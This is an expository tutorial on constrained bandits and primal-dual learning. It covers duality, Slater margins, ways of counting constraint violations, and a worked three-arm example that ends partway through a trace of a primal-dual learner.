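# Constrained bandits and primal-dual learning under safety constraints

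## The problem, and its solution when the averages are known

A constrained bandit is a mathematical model of repeated choice under uncertainty. In each round, a learner picks one option from a fixed set. Each option has an average reward and an average cost, and the learner knows neither. It has to earn as much reward as it can while keeping expected cost under a limit. *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett, 2024) gives the examples of a drug that relieves a symptom but has side effects, and of app notifications that keep customers engaged until some tire of them and opt out.

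A common way to solve such problems is the primal-dual method. The learner puts a weight on cost and favours the action with the highest reward minus weighted cost. It raises the weight when its cost has run over the limit and lowers it when its cost has run under. It is easiest to work out where the right weight comes from, and how large it can get, when the learner already knows the average rewards and costs, because the problem is then a small linear program.

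### Bandits, regret and confidence bounds

Without costs, the problem is the multi-armed bandit, named after a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown payoffs. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) sets out the basic version. In each of T rounds, the learner pulls one of K arms and observes a reward between 0 and 1, drawn independently from that arm's fixed distribution. It doesn't learn what reward the other arms would have given. Similarly, a news site that picks a headline for each visitor learns whether the visitor clicked on that headline, but not whether they would have clicked on another. The learner therefore has to explore by pulling arms that look poor to find out whether they really are, and each such pull may lose some reward.

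Regret adds up those losses. Write r(a) for the mean reward of arm a and r_max for the highest mean. If the learner pulls arm a_t in round t, its regret after T rounds is

R(T) = T · r_max − Σ_t r(a_t).

If three arms, A, B and C, have mean rewards 0.4, 0.8 and 0.5, a learner that always pulls C earns on average 0.3 less per round than one that always pulls B, or 3,000 less over 10,000 rounds. A useful algorithm has regret that grows more slowly than T, so its average loss per round goes to zero.

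The standard tool for this is the confidence bound. After n pulls of an arm, the observed average lies within a radius of √(2 ln T / n) of the true mean, with very high probability. Under the upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule, the learner pulls the arm whose observed average plus radius is highest. An arm can rank highest because its average is high, so pulling it probably yields a high reward, or because the learner has tried it so rarely that its radius is still wide, so pulling it is informative.

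To see why this works, suppose every true mean lies inside its interval. Then the best arm's upper bound is at least r_max, and the learner pulls another arm a only if a's upper bound is at least as high. Since a's upper bound exceeds r(a) by at most two radii, the loss from the pull, r_max − r(a), is at most the width of a's interval. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) bases its analysis of UCB on this lemma. In the example, with T = 10,000, the learner stops pulling A after about 460 pulls and C after about 820, because their intervals are then narrower than their gaps to B, which are 0.4 and 0.3. Total regret is at most about 430.

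In general, the learner pulls an arm with gap Δ on the order of ln T / Δ² times and loses Δ each time, so regret grows like the sum of ln T / Δ over the inferior arms. *Why Most Optimism Bandit Algorithms Have the Same Regret Analysis* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) shows that essentially one proof covers a whole family of such rules. The proof needs only confidence intervals that hold with high probability and shrink at the usual rate. When some gap is tiny, ln T / Δ is too large to be useful. Adding up the interval widths directly instead gives a bound of order √(KT ln T) for any gaps.

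### Adding a cost and a threshold

Now let every pull produce a random cost as well as a reward, with mean cost c(a) between 0 and 1.

| Arm | Mean reward | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Suppose the threshold τ, the highest expected cost a policy may have, is 0.3. A learner using plain UCB would settle on B, whose expected cost is twice the threshold.

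A policy gives the probability of each action. In a bandit, it is a distribution π over the arms, with expected reward r(π) = Σ_a π(a) r(a) and expected cost c(π) = Σ_a π(a) c(a). The constraint is c(π) ≤ τ. Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues (2020) study this form of the problem in *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints*. A limit on a total budget, or on the mean cost of each arm pulled, would be a different constraint.

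With a constraint, regret must be measured against the best policy that satisfies it. A learner that ignores the limit and pulls B in every round earns more than this benchmark, so its regret is negative. Regret is therefore informative only when reported with violation, which is the cost above the threshold summed over rounds.

The same problem arises when decisions come in sequences. In an episodic problem, each episode has H steps. At each step the learner observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and a cost, and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. The threshold applies to the expected total cost of an episode, and a policy gives a probability for each action in each state at each step. This is usually called a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured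 Constrained MDPs* (2026) uses this setup, with thresholds between 0 and H. A bandit is an episodic problem with one state and one step. Much of the reasoning below carries over to longer episodes if we describe a policy by its occupancy measure, which is the probability that it visits each state and action at each step.

### The linear program over arms

A learner that knows all the averages faces this problem:

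maximise Σ_a π(a) r(a)

subject to Σ_a π(a) c(a) ≤ τ, Σ_a π(a) = 1, and π(a) ≥ 0 for every arm.

Both the objective and the constraints are linear in the K probabilities, so this is a linear program.

The unknown is a distribution over arms because, with a cost threshold, a mixture can earn more than any single arm the threshold allows. In an ordinary bandit the best arm does at least as well as any mixture, since an average of several rewards cannot exceed the largest of them. Here, B alone exceeds the cost threshold, and the best of the other arms is C, with reward 0.5. If the learner plays B with probability p and A otherwise, its expected cost is 0.1 + 0.5p and its expected reward is 0.4 + 0.4p. The cost reaches the threshold of 0.3 at p = 0.4, where the reward is 0.56, which is 0.06 more than C earns at the same expected cost.

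If we plot each arm as a point, with cost on the horizontal axis and reward on the vertical one, the policies fill the triangle with corners A, B and C. The best permitted policy is the highest point of the triangle with cost at most 0.3. That point lies on the edge from A to B, and C lies below this edge. If C's mean reward were above 0.56, C would lie above the edge, and pulling C every time would be best. So the optimum is a single arm when the threshold coincides with a corner of the upper boundary or when the limit does not bind. Otherwise it is a mixture. In problems with many steps, too, an optimal policy for a CMDP is generally random, as Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, whereas an unconstrained decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy.

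With m cost constraints, the mixture never needs more than m + 1 arms, however large K is. If a linear program of this kind has a solution, it has one at a corner of the feasible region, and at a corner in K dimensions at least K independent constraints hold with equality. Only m + 1 of the constraints are not of the form π(a) ≥ 0, namely the m cost limits and the requirement that the probabilities sum to one. So at least K − m − 1 of the equalities have the form π(a) = 0, which leaves at most m + 1 arms with positive probability. Pacchiano and colleagues proved this for one constraint in 2020, and *Convex Methods for Constrained Linear Bandits* (2023) extends the result to arbitrary action sets.

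With one constraint, then, nobody needs a general solver. It is enough to check each permitted arm alone and each pair with one arm below the threshold and one above it. In such a pair the costlier arm gets probability

(τ − c_low) / (c_high − c_low),

which for A and B is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The candidates in the example are A alone at 0.4, C alone at 0.5, and the mixture of A and B at 0.56.

Changing its policy from round to round cannot earn a learner more expected reward than the linear program's optimum if its expected cost, averaged over the run, stays within the threshold. The average of the policies it plays is itself a policy, with the average reward and the average cost, so the linear program already includes it. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *An Efficient Pessimistic-Optimistic Algorithm for Stochastic Linear Bandits with General Constraints*, prove a version of this and therefore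 use the optimum as their regret benchmark.

The learner can also reach 0.56 on average without randomizing. *Asymptotically Optimal Multi-Armed Bandit Policies under a Cost Constraint* (2015) observes that when the costs are rational numbers, a fixed block of pulls can replace the random mixture, in an order that keeps the running cost within its allowance. Here the block A, A, B, A, B works. The expected total cost after each pull is 0.1, 0.2, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.5, against allowances of 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5. But this respects the limit only as a running total, because in a round where the learner is certain to pull B, its expected cost is 0.6, above the per-round limit of 0.3.

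### A price on cost

The linear program has a second form, in which the limit disappears and a price takes its place. Define the Lagrangian

L(π, λ) = r(π) + λ (τ − c(π)), with λ ≥ 0.

The number λ is the multiplier, or dual variable. The learner pays λ for each unit of cost and receives a fixed credit of λτ that does not depend on what it does. For a given λ the maximisation over policies is easy, since nothing restricts the policy any more. As Liu and colleagues note, one of the best responses is always a single action, the one with the highest reward minus priced cost, r(a) − λ c(a). The value of that best response, with the credit included, is the dual function:

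D(λ) = max_a [ r(a) + λ (τ − c(a)) ].

For the three arms it looks like this.

| λ | A: 0.4 + 0.2λ | B: 0.8 − 0.3λ | C: 0.5 | D(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 1.2 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.64 |

Every entry in the last column is at least 0.56, the optimum of the constrained problem. This is weak duality, and it holds for any λ ≥ 0. A policy within the threshold has τ − c(π) ≥ 0, so its Lagrangian is at least its reward, and the maximum of the Lagrangian over all policies is at least as large. The smallest value of D equals the constrained optimum exactly, a result called strong duality that is harder to prove. In the example, the minimum is at λ = 0.8, where the rising line for A crosses the falling line for B.

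One can prove strong duality by asking what happens as the threshold moves. Let v(t) be the best expected reward under threshold t. This function cannot fall as t rises, because a looser limit rules out fewer policies. It is also concave: to do at least as well as the average of v(t₁) and v(t₂) at the midpoint of the two thresholds, toss a fair coin between the two best policies. A concave function has, at any interior point of its range, a straight line that touches it there and lies on or above it everywhere else. Let λ* be the slope of such a line at τ. A policy π can earn at most v(c(π)), so

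r(π) ≤ v(c(π)) ≤ v(τ) + λ* (c(π) − τ).

Moving the last term to the left gives L(π, λ*) ≤ v(τ) for every policy. Hence D(λ*) ≤ v(τ), and weak duality gives the reverse inequality. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) uses the same concavity argument for problems with many steps, even though the reward there is not a concave function of the policy's action probabilities.

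The proof also shows that the multiplier is the slope of v, the reward gained per unit of extra threshold. For the three arms, v rises in a straight line from 0.4 at threshold 0.1 to 0.8 at threshold 0.6, a slope of 0.8. If the threshold rises from 0.3 to 0.35, the learner can play B half the time and earn a reward of 0.60, a gain of 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. Above a threshold of 0.6, the limit no longer binds, B alone is optimal, and the multiplier is zero.

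When the optimum mixes two arms, both must come out equal at the optimal price; otherwise the learner would do better to drop the worse one. This gives the multiplier directly, as the reward gap over the cost gap:

λ* = (r_B − r_A) / (c_B − c_A) = 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

At that price A and B tie at 0.56 and C scores 0.5, which is why C gets no probability.

At λ = 0.8, A and B tie, so every mixture of them has the same Lagrangian value. That includes playing B all the time, which exceeds the limit with a cost of 0.6, and playing A all the time, which gives up 0.16 of reward. To single out the 60/40 split, we also need the condition that the limit holds with equality when the multiplier is positive. Changing λ slightly does not help, since just below 0.8 the best response is B alone and just above it is A alone. Fixing a penalty weight in advance and maximising reward minus penalty therefore does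 not solve the constrained problem in general, even with the ideal weight. The 2026 paper *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* makes the same point about episodes and concludes that the tradeoff has to adjust during learning.

### The Slater margin and the size of the multiplier

A learner that has to find λ* by trial needs to know roughly how far up to look. If it caps its multiplier at 0.5, say, B scores 0.65 against 0.5 for A, and the learner stays on B for good. A cap is safe only if it lies above λ*, and the quantity that supplies one is the Slater margin. For thresholds τ_1, …, τ_m and costs c_1, …, c_m it is

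ρ = max_π min_i (τ_i − c_i(π)),

the largest gap below the threshold that any policy can achieve on all constraints at once. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this definition. The Slater condition is that ρ is positive, in other words that some policy is strictly safe. In the running example the cheapest policy is A alone, so ρ = 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2.

ρ can be zero even when each constraint can be met with room to spare on its own, because a single policy has to meet them all at once. Suppose one arm has costs 0.1 and 0.5 on two constraints, the other has costs 0.5 and 0.1, and both thresholds are 0.3. Each constraint can be met with room of 0.2 by playing the arm that costs 0.1 on it. But the only policy that meets both constraints plays each arm with probability 1/2, which costs exactly 0.3 on each, so ρ is zero.

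The bound on the multiplier follows in one line from strong duality. Write r* for the best permitted reward and let π̄ be any strictly safe policy. Since D(λ*) is a maximum over all policies, it is at least the value at π̄:

r* = D(λ*) ≥ r(π̄) + λ* (τ − c(π̄)).

Rearranged,

λ* ≤ (r* − r(π̄)) / (τ − c(π̄)).

The optimal price is at most the gap between the optimal reward and the reward of a strictly safe policy, divided by that policy's margin. With A as the safe policy, the bound is (0.56 − 0.4)/0.2 = 0.8, which is exact because A belongs to the optimal mixture and the inequality above is then an equality. An even mixture of A and C, with reward 0.45 and cost 0.2, is also strictly safe but gives the looser bound 0.11/0.1 = 1.1.

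*Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves the bound for decision processes with one constraint. With several constraints, the same argument limits the sum of the multipliers. *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) shows that this sum is at most 1/ρ for rewards between 0 and 1. In episodes of H steps, the total reward can reach H, so the bound becomes H/ρ.

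A learner that is still estimating the averages cannot use r*, so its cap on the multiplier depends on the information it is given beforehand. Given only ρ = 0.2, it can cap the multiplier at 1/0.2 = 5. Given A as a baseline (a policy known in advance to be safe), with its reward of 0.4 and margin of 0.2, it can cap the multiplier at (1 − 0.4)/0.2 = 3.

Ding and colleagues also use the bound on λ* to separate the reward shortfall from the excess cost. Analyses of primal-dual methods tend to show only that the shortfall plus some weight W times the excess cost is at most ε. On its own this does not limit the excess cost, because a policy with excess cost may have a negative shortfall. But the line that touches v implies that no policy beats r* by more than λ* times its excess cost. So if W is larger than λ*, the excess cost is at most ε/(W − λ*). Choosing such a W requires an upper bound on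 λ*.

All of this weakens as the margin ρ approaches zero, although a small margin does not always require a large multiplier. If the threshold in the example is lowered to 0.11, ρ drops to 0.01, but the multiplier stays at 0.8 because v is still on the same linear segment. However, the cap of 1/ρ rises to 100, and a learner that does not know the averages cannot rule out needing most of that range. Some problems do need a large multiplier. If the threshold stays at 0.3 but A has cost 0.29 and B has cost 0.31, the best policy is an even mixture with reward 0.6, and the multiplier is 0.4/0.02 = 20. An error of 0.01 in the threshold, or in both arms' estimated costs, then changes the best achievable reward by 0.2.

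When the margin is exactly zero, the optimal multiplier is no longer unique. If the threshold is 0.1, only A is allowed, and D(λ) equals 0.4 for every λ from 0.8 upwards, so all of these multipliers are optimal. Strong duality still holds, because it holds for any linear program with a solution, but the set of optimal multipliers has no upper bound. If the threshold is 0.05, no policy satisfies the constraint and D(λ) decreases without bound as λ grows, so a primal-dual learner would keep increasing its multiplier forever.

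The margin ρ also affects how fast a learner recovers from a price that is too high. The learner lowers the price when cost is below the threshold, and no policy has an average cost more than ρ below it. If ρ is zero, no policy can bring the price back down on average.

A small margin also makes learning harder, because the learner needs a confidence radius about as small as the margin to be confident that an arm's mean cost is below the threshold. If the radius after n pulls is √(2 ln T / n) and T = 10,000, a margin of 0.2 takes about 460 pulls, while a margin of 0.01 takes about 184,000, many times the length of the run. In 2020, Pacchiano and colleagues proved a lower bound that reflects this difficulty. For any algorithm, and for long enough runs, there is a problem on which regret is at least of order 1/d² or √(KT), whichever is larger, where d is the margin of a known safe arm. They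 also gave an algorithm whose regret is of order √(KT)/d, up to logarithmic factors. In 2024, Pacchiano and colleagues improved the factor 1/d to (1 − r₀)/d, where r₀ is the safe arm's reward. For arm A, this lowers the factor from 5 to 3. The same ratio caps the multiplier for a learner with A as its baseline.

A positive margin may not be necessary. In *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition*, Yu, Lee and Lee (2026) add a regularising term to the multiplier update, which keeps the multiplier stable without requiring a strictly safe policy. For random constraints, they obtain expected regret of order √T and expected violation of order √T log T. Their setting is online convex optimisation, where the learner normally sees the whole loss function after each round, whereas a bandit learner observes only one reward and one cost.

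## Choosing the constraint and how to count violations

So far the threshold of 0.3 has applied to the expected cost of a policy. A designer can apply it in other ways, and the choice affects which arms the learner may pull, how much reward it can earn, and what counts as a violation.

### From each action to the final total

The strictest common limit applies to each action, so the learner may only pull arms whose mean cost is at most the threshold. In the running example, this rules out B, so the learner does best by always pulling C, for a reward of 0.5. If the limit applies instead to the mean cost of each round's policy, the learner can play B with probability 0.4 and A otherwise, which earns 0.56 on average. Pacchiano and colleagues study both forms, turning to the second because a limit on each action often makes the learner too conservative.

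The right constraint depends on whether costs can be pooled across rounds. Suppose each round is a patient and the cost is the expected harm from a drug. Under the limit on policies, two patients in five receive a drug whose expected harm is twice the threshold, and giving the other three a mild drug does not reduce the harm to those two. But if each round is an app notification and the cost is the chance that a customer opts out, the company probably cares only about the overall opt-out rate, so pooling is harmless.

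Liu and colleagues use a looser limit, which requires the expected total cost after every round t to be at most t times the threshold. The learner can therefore exceed the threshold in some rounds if earlier rounds were far enough below it. If it pulls A for 600 rounds, at 0.2 below the threshold per round, the expected total is 120 below the limit, and 400 rounds of B then use up exactly that margin. The reverse order breaks this limit, because after 400 rounds of B the expected total is 240 and the limit is 120. It still satisfies the loosest limit, which applies only to the total at the end.

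| Limit on expected cost applies to | A best plan for 1,000 rounds | Reward per round |
|---|---|---|
| each action | C every time | 0.50 |
| each policy | B with probability 0.4, otherwise A | 0.56 |
| the running total | A for 600 rounds, then B for 400 | 0.56 |
| the total at the end | B for 400 rounds, then A for 600 | 0.56 |

A learner that satisfies the limit in one row also satisfies those in the rows below. The reward stops rising after the second row because, as the previous section showed, changing policy from round to round cannot beat the best fixed mixture. So the two looser limits help only a learner that is still exploring. Pacchiano and colleagues point out that a learner must know a safe action in advance to respect a limit on actions or policies from the first round. Under a limit on the final total, it can try all three arms immediately and make up for any excess later.

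### A budget that ends the process

A budget can also stop the learner. In *Bandits with Knapsacks* (Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2013), each pull yields a reward and uses up a random amount, between 0 and 1, of each of several resources. Every resource has a fixed budget, and the process stops as soon as total consumption of any one of them exceeds its budget. Time is also a resource, with a budget of T, and each pull uses one unit of it. A typical case is a retailer with limited stock who tries different prices on a limited number of customers.

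With the same three arms, a cost budget of 300 and 1,000 rounds, a learner that always pulls B runs out of budget after about 500 rounds and earns about 400. One that always pulls A also earns about 400, but finishes with 200 of its budget unspent. A learner that pulls A 60% of the time and B 40% uses up its budget at about the last round and earns close to 560. Mixing can help far more when there are several kinds of resource. Badanidiyuru and colleagues give an example with d arms, where each arm gives a reward of 1 and uses up a different resource. A learner that rotates through the arms earns d times as much as one that pulls only one arm.

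This problem has no violations to count. A learner that overspends loses the reward from the remaining rounds, so regret alone measures performance. The 2013 algorithms have regret of order √(K·OPT) + OPT·√(K/b), up to logarithmic factors, where OPT is the best achievable expected total reward and b is the smallest budget. For the example, this is roughly 100 before constants and logarithms. Badanidiyuru and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate in the worst case by more than logarithmic factors.

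### Expected and realised cost

The knapsack budget applies to actual costs, while the four limits in the table apply to expected cost, which averages over the noise. Over a long run the two tend to agree. Liu and colleagues prove that, under their algorithm, the realised running total also stays within its limit after t rounds, except with a probability that shrinks like exp(−ρ√t/50) for one constraint. This guarantee takes many rounds to become useful. With a Slater margin ρ of 0.2, the size of the exponent is 0.4 after 10,000 rounds and 4 after a million.

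In a single round, the realised cost can differ greatly from the expected cost. Suppose a pull has cost 1 if it causes a side effect and 0 otherwise. Arm C's expected cost is then exactly at the threshold of 0.3, yet 30% of its pulls exceed the threshold, compared with 10% for arm A. A designer who tolerates at most a 10% chance of exceeding the threshold in any round can use only A, and one who tolerates at most 5% cannot use any arm.

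Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, study a limit of this kind: in each round, the realised cost must stay within the threshold with probability at least 1 − δ. If every action's cost were equally noisy, this would amount to a lower threshold on expected cost. In their model the noise depends on the action. The learner sees a description of a patient, say, and picks a dose. A known increasing function g turns the dose into a strength between 0 and 1, which multiplies both the patient's mean cost c and the noise around it. A dose is certainly acceptable if

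g(dose) · (c + κ√(2 ln(1/δ))) ≤ τ,

where κ bounds the spread of the noise. For a patient with c = 0.5, κ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the bracket is about 0.80, so the strength can be at most 0.37. A limit on expected cost would allow a strength of 0.6, at which symmetric noise pushes the cost over the threshold half the time.

Because c is unknown, the learner uses a pessimistic estimate of cost and an optimistic estimate of reward. It doesn't need to be given a safe action, because a dose of zero has zero cost. When reward and cost are linear in the patient's features, its regret grows in proportion to the number of features and to √T, up to logarithmic factors. In Dragazis and Pacchiano's experiments, it exceeded the threshold in 0.02% of rounds at every threshold tried. An algorithm that limits only expected cost did so in 24% of rounds at the tightest threshold and 13% at the loosest. This gap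 is unsurprising because the second algorithm was not designed to control realised cost, and Dragazis and Pacchiano say the comparison is not entirely appropriate. Still, the results show that limiting expected cost may do little to control the cost of single rounds.

The regret bound does not depend on δ, but it also excludes the reward lost by using a strength of 0.37 instead of 0.6, because the benchmark must satisfy the same realised-cost limit. Similarly, a learner that always pulls C has zero regret if the limit applies to each action, but a regret of 0.06 per round if it applies to policies. Regret figures are therefore comparable only between algorithms that face the same constraint.

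### A floor on reward

In a conservative bandit, the learner has to stay close to the reward of a default arm that is already in use. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, motivate this with a company that wants to test new versions of its website but cannot afford to lose more than 10% of its current revenue at any time. If the default arm has mean reward r₀ and the company tolerates a loss of a fraction α, the requirement is

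Σ_{s ≤ t} r(a_s) ≥ (1 − α) r₀ t for every t.

With C as the default and α = 0.1, the floor is 0.45 per round. Each pull of C adds 0.05 to a reserve and each pull of A removes 0.05, so the learner can try A once for every pull of C. B adds 0.35 per pull, and its high cost is ignored. This constraint is a limit on the running total of cost, with cost defined as 1 minus the reward. Unlike cost constraints in general, it is always satisfied by the arm with the highest reward. It therefore never lowers the reward a fully informed learner can earn, and reduces reward only by restricting exploration.

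Wu and colleagues calculate how much regret this constraint adds. A naive learner first plays the default until it has a reserve large enough for all later exploration, which multiplies its worst-case regret by a factor of order 1/(α r₀), or 20 in the example. Their algorithm pulls the arm that UCB recommends whenever a pessimistic estimate of the reserve allows it, and the default arm otherwise. Its regret exceeds that of ordinary UCB only by a term of order K/(α r₀), up to logarithmic factors, and this term does not multiply √T. They also prove that this is close to the best possible in the worst case, even for a learner that has to meet the floor only at the end. In their simulations, however, an algorithm that had to meet the floor only at the end did noticeably better, because it could explore early.

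*Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses a stricter form, in which the expected reward of each action taken must reach the required fraction of the baseline's. Surplus reward from earlier rounds cannot offset a worse action under that rule, so the learner in the example could never try A.

### Weak and strong counts

Most algorithms for unknown costs break the limit at times, so a designer also has to decide how to add up the violations. Write π_t for the policy in round t and [x]₊ for the larger of x and 0, with r* as before. There are two ways to sum each quantity:

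weak regret = Σ_t (r* − r(π_t)), strong regret = Σ_t [r* − r(π_t)]₊

weak violation = Σ_t (c(π_t) − τ), strong violation = Σ_t [c(π_t) − τ]₊

When there are several constraints, researchers usually report the one with the largest sum. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) describe both strong and weak sums for episodic problems in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, and note that the weak sums allow "error cancellations". A bound on a strong sum implies the same bound on the weak one, but not vice versa.

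Consider a learner that plays B in two rounds of every five and A in the other three. The best permitted reward is 0.56.

| | Each round of A | Each round of B | Weak sum, 5 rounds | Strong sum, 5 rounds | Weak sum, 1,000 rounds | Strong sum, 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 0.16 | −0.24 | 0 | 0.48 | 0 | 96 |
| Violation | −0.20 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 120 |

This learner is perfect by the weak sums, although its policy's cost is twice the threshold in 400 rounds. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point with a learner that is unsafe in every second episode and still has zero weak regret. Basic primal-dual learners do behave like this, because their underlying method tends to converge on average while the current policy keeps oscillating.

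The counts correspond to the limits in the first table. Weak violation is the amount by which the running total exceeds its allowance. A learner therefore meets the limit on the final total if its weak violation is at most zero at the end, and the limit on the running total if its weak violation is at most zero after every round. Strong violation is zero exactly when every policy satisfies the threshold.

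This also explains why strong violation has to use the policy's expected cost and not the cost of the arm drawn. Suppose a learner that has finished learning plays the optimal mixture for 1,000 rounds. It draws B about 400 times, and if each draw counted as an excess of 0.3, the total would again be about 120 and would grow in proportion to the length of the run. For this reason, *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues, 2026) defines the strong count through the policy. Counting by the arm drawn would in effect impose the limit on each action, which would rule out the mixture. Counting realised costs would be worse still, because even a learner that always pulls A would accumulate violations. If costs are either 0 or 1, it incurs a cost of 1 about 100 times in 1,000 rounds, each time exceeding the threshold by 0.7, for a total of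 about 70. For weak sums the choice hardly matters, since the noise largely cancels. Stradi and colleagues note that the realised signed total exceeds the strong count by at most order √T, up to logarithmic factors.

The distinction is slightly artificial. The learner that alternates and the learner that mixes both pull B about 400 times, at about the same total cost, yet the strong violation is 120 for the first and 0 for the second. They differ only in that the first is certain to pull B in particular rounds. This difference is more tangible when one policy serves many people before it changes. If a website updates its policy once a day, for example, the alternating learner gives every visitor B on some days. Müller and colleagues defend the strong count with the example of a vehicle that hits a wall in one episode and drives overly carefully in the next. That is a good argument against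 cancelling across episodes, but a policy that hits the wall at random, rarely enough to keep its expected cost under the threshold, also has no strong violation. A designer who wants to rule out that policy needs a limit on realised cost or a lower threshold.

Strong regret needs less separate attention than strong violation. Recall that no policy beats r* by more than λ* times its excess cost. Hence

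strong regret ≤ weak regret + λ* · strong violation.

For the alternating learner, the right-hand side is 0 + 0.8 × 120 = 96, which equals its strong regret. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) uses this argument to bound strong regret from bounds on weak regret and strong violation. A learner that does not know λ* has to replace it with a cap such as 1/ρ, which here gives 600 instead of 96. Still, if an algorithm's weak regret and strong violation both grow more slowly than T, so does its strong regret. Strong violation can be large even when the weak sums are small.

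Strong guarantees are harder to get for primal-dual methods. In 2020, Efroni and colleagues proved strong bounds that grow with the square root of the number of episodes, but only for algorithms that solve a linear program before each episode. For their primal-dual algorithms, they could bound only the weak sums. In 2024, Müller and colleagues gave the first efficient primal-dual algorithm with sublinear strong bounds. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) reduces strong violation to logarithmic growth, with strong regret of order T^(5/6). Ignoring constants, T^(5/6) is 100,000 over a million episodes, compared with 1,000 for √T.

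### Identifying a good policy

Weak guarantees are enough for someone who only wants a good policy at the end. For example, the alternating learner's policies average to the 60/40 mixture, which is optimal. But if only the final policy matters, there is no reason to count reward and cost along the way. The learner can explore freely and recommend a policy once it has enough evidence, and it should minimise the number of pulls before it stops. This is called pure exploration. It suits a test phase with its own budget, but is less suitable for a business that has to earn while it learns. As Wu and colleagues remark, telling two close options apart can take too long, and a company that stops early gives up the possible improvement.

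*Learning to Explore With Lagrangians For Bandits Under Unknown Constraints* (Das and Basu, 2026) treats this problem for unknown linear constraints. With probability at least 1 − δ, the recommended policy must satisfy the constraints and earn within a tolerance r of the best permitted reward. The tolerance is needed because the learner can only estimate the constraints. In the running example, the optimal probability of B is 0.2/(c(B) − 0.1), so overestimating B's mean cost by 0.01 changes it from 0.400 to 0.392, and no finite number of pulls can determine it exactly. In a small example from the paper, shifting one constraint by 0.005 changes the optimal policy and raises the number of pulls needed to the order of 40,000.

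Das and Basu start from a known lower bound for the case where the constraints are given. To be confident in its answer, the learner has to rule out every set of mean rewards under which a different policy would be clearly better. The alternative hardest to rule out determines the characteristic time T*, and any valid algorithm needs at least T* · ln(1/(2.4δ)) pulls on average. They extend this to unknown constraints by adding multipliers to the optimisation problem that defines T*, and by replacing the set of permitted policies with an optimistic estimate that contains the true set with high probability. This estimate also contains some policies that break the constraints, so the algorithm can't stop until its estimates of both rewards and costs are accurate enough.

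Two algorithms follow from this. LATS recomputes the ideal proportions of pulls in every round and pulls an arm that lags behind its share. LAGEX avoids solving that problem in full each time by treating the choice of proportions as a game against an opponent that picks the most confusing alternative. As δ goes to zero, the expected number of pulls LAGEX makes, divided by ln(1/δ), is at most T*. In this limit, not knowing the constraints does not increase this ratio. The bound for LATS is larger by a factor of about 1 + s, where s is the ratio of the largest to the smallest constraint slack at the optimal policy. If one constraint binds there and another does not, s is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. This is a serious weakness because constraints matter mostly when they bind.

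Das and Basu tested both algorithms on simulated problems with seven arms and on film ratings from the IMDB database. LAGEX needed the fewest pulls of all the algorithms that had to estimate the constraints. It needed only slightly more pulls than algorithms that knew the constraints on a hard simulated problem, but clearly more on an easy one. The limiting result therefore understates how many extra pulls estimation requires at ordinary confidence levels. The film task was to spread weight over 12 films, with at most 0.3 on action films and at least 0.3 on family and drama films. LAGEX again did best, while LATS was indistinguishable from pulling all arms equally often.

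## Running a basic primal-dual learner

A learner that has to earn reward while it explores can find the right multiplier on cost by trial and error. It starts the multiplier λ_t at zero and corrects it after every pull. It needs to know the number of rounds T, a step size η and a maximum multiplier Λ in advance. In round t, it takes these steps.

1. For each arm, compute an optimistic reward (the observed average plus the confidence radius) and an optimistic cost (the observed average minus the radius), and keep both between 0 and 1.
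2. Pull the arm a_t with the highest optimistic reward minus λ_t times its optimistic cost.
3. Observe the reward and the cost of that pull, and update the arm's averages.
4. Add η times the observed cost minus the threshold to the multiplier. This raises the multiplier if the cost exceeded the threshold and lowers it otherwise.
5. If the result is below 0, set it to 0. If it is above Λ, set it to Λ.

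Step 2 maximises the optimistic Lagrangian over all policies, because some single arm is always a best response to a given multiplier. The optimistic estimates give a rarely tried arm a high reward and a low cost, so the learner will try it. Step 4 is gradient descent on the dual function D(λ) from the first section. The slope of D at λ_t is the threshold minus the cost of the best response, and the learner moves the multiplier against that slope.

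### A trace with known averages

Suppose the learner already knows the three arms' averages, so only the multiplier has to adjust. The threshold is 0.3, the step size is 0.1, and ties go to the arm with the lower cost. Pulling B then raises the multiplier by 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, and pulling A lowers it by 0.02.

| Round | λ | A: 0.4 − 0.1λ | B: 0.8 − 0.6λ | Arm pulled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.800 | B |
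| 2 | 0.03 | 0.397 | 0.782 | B |
| 27 | 0.78 | 0.322 | 0.332 | B |
| 28 | 0.81 | 0.319 | 0.314 | A |
| 29 | 0.79 | 0.321 | 0.326 | B |
| 30 | 0.82 | 0.318 | 0.308 | A |
| 31 | 0.80 | 0.320 | 0.320 | A |
| 32 | 0.78 | 0.322 | 0.332 | B |
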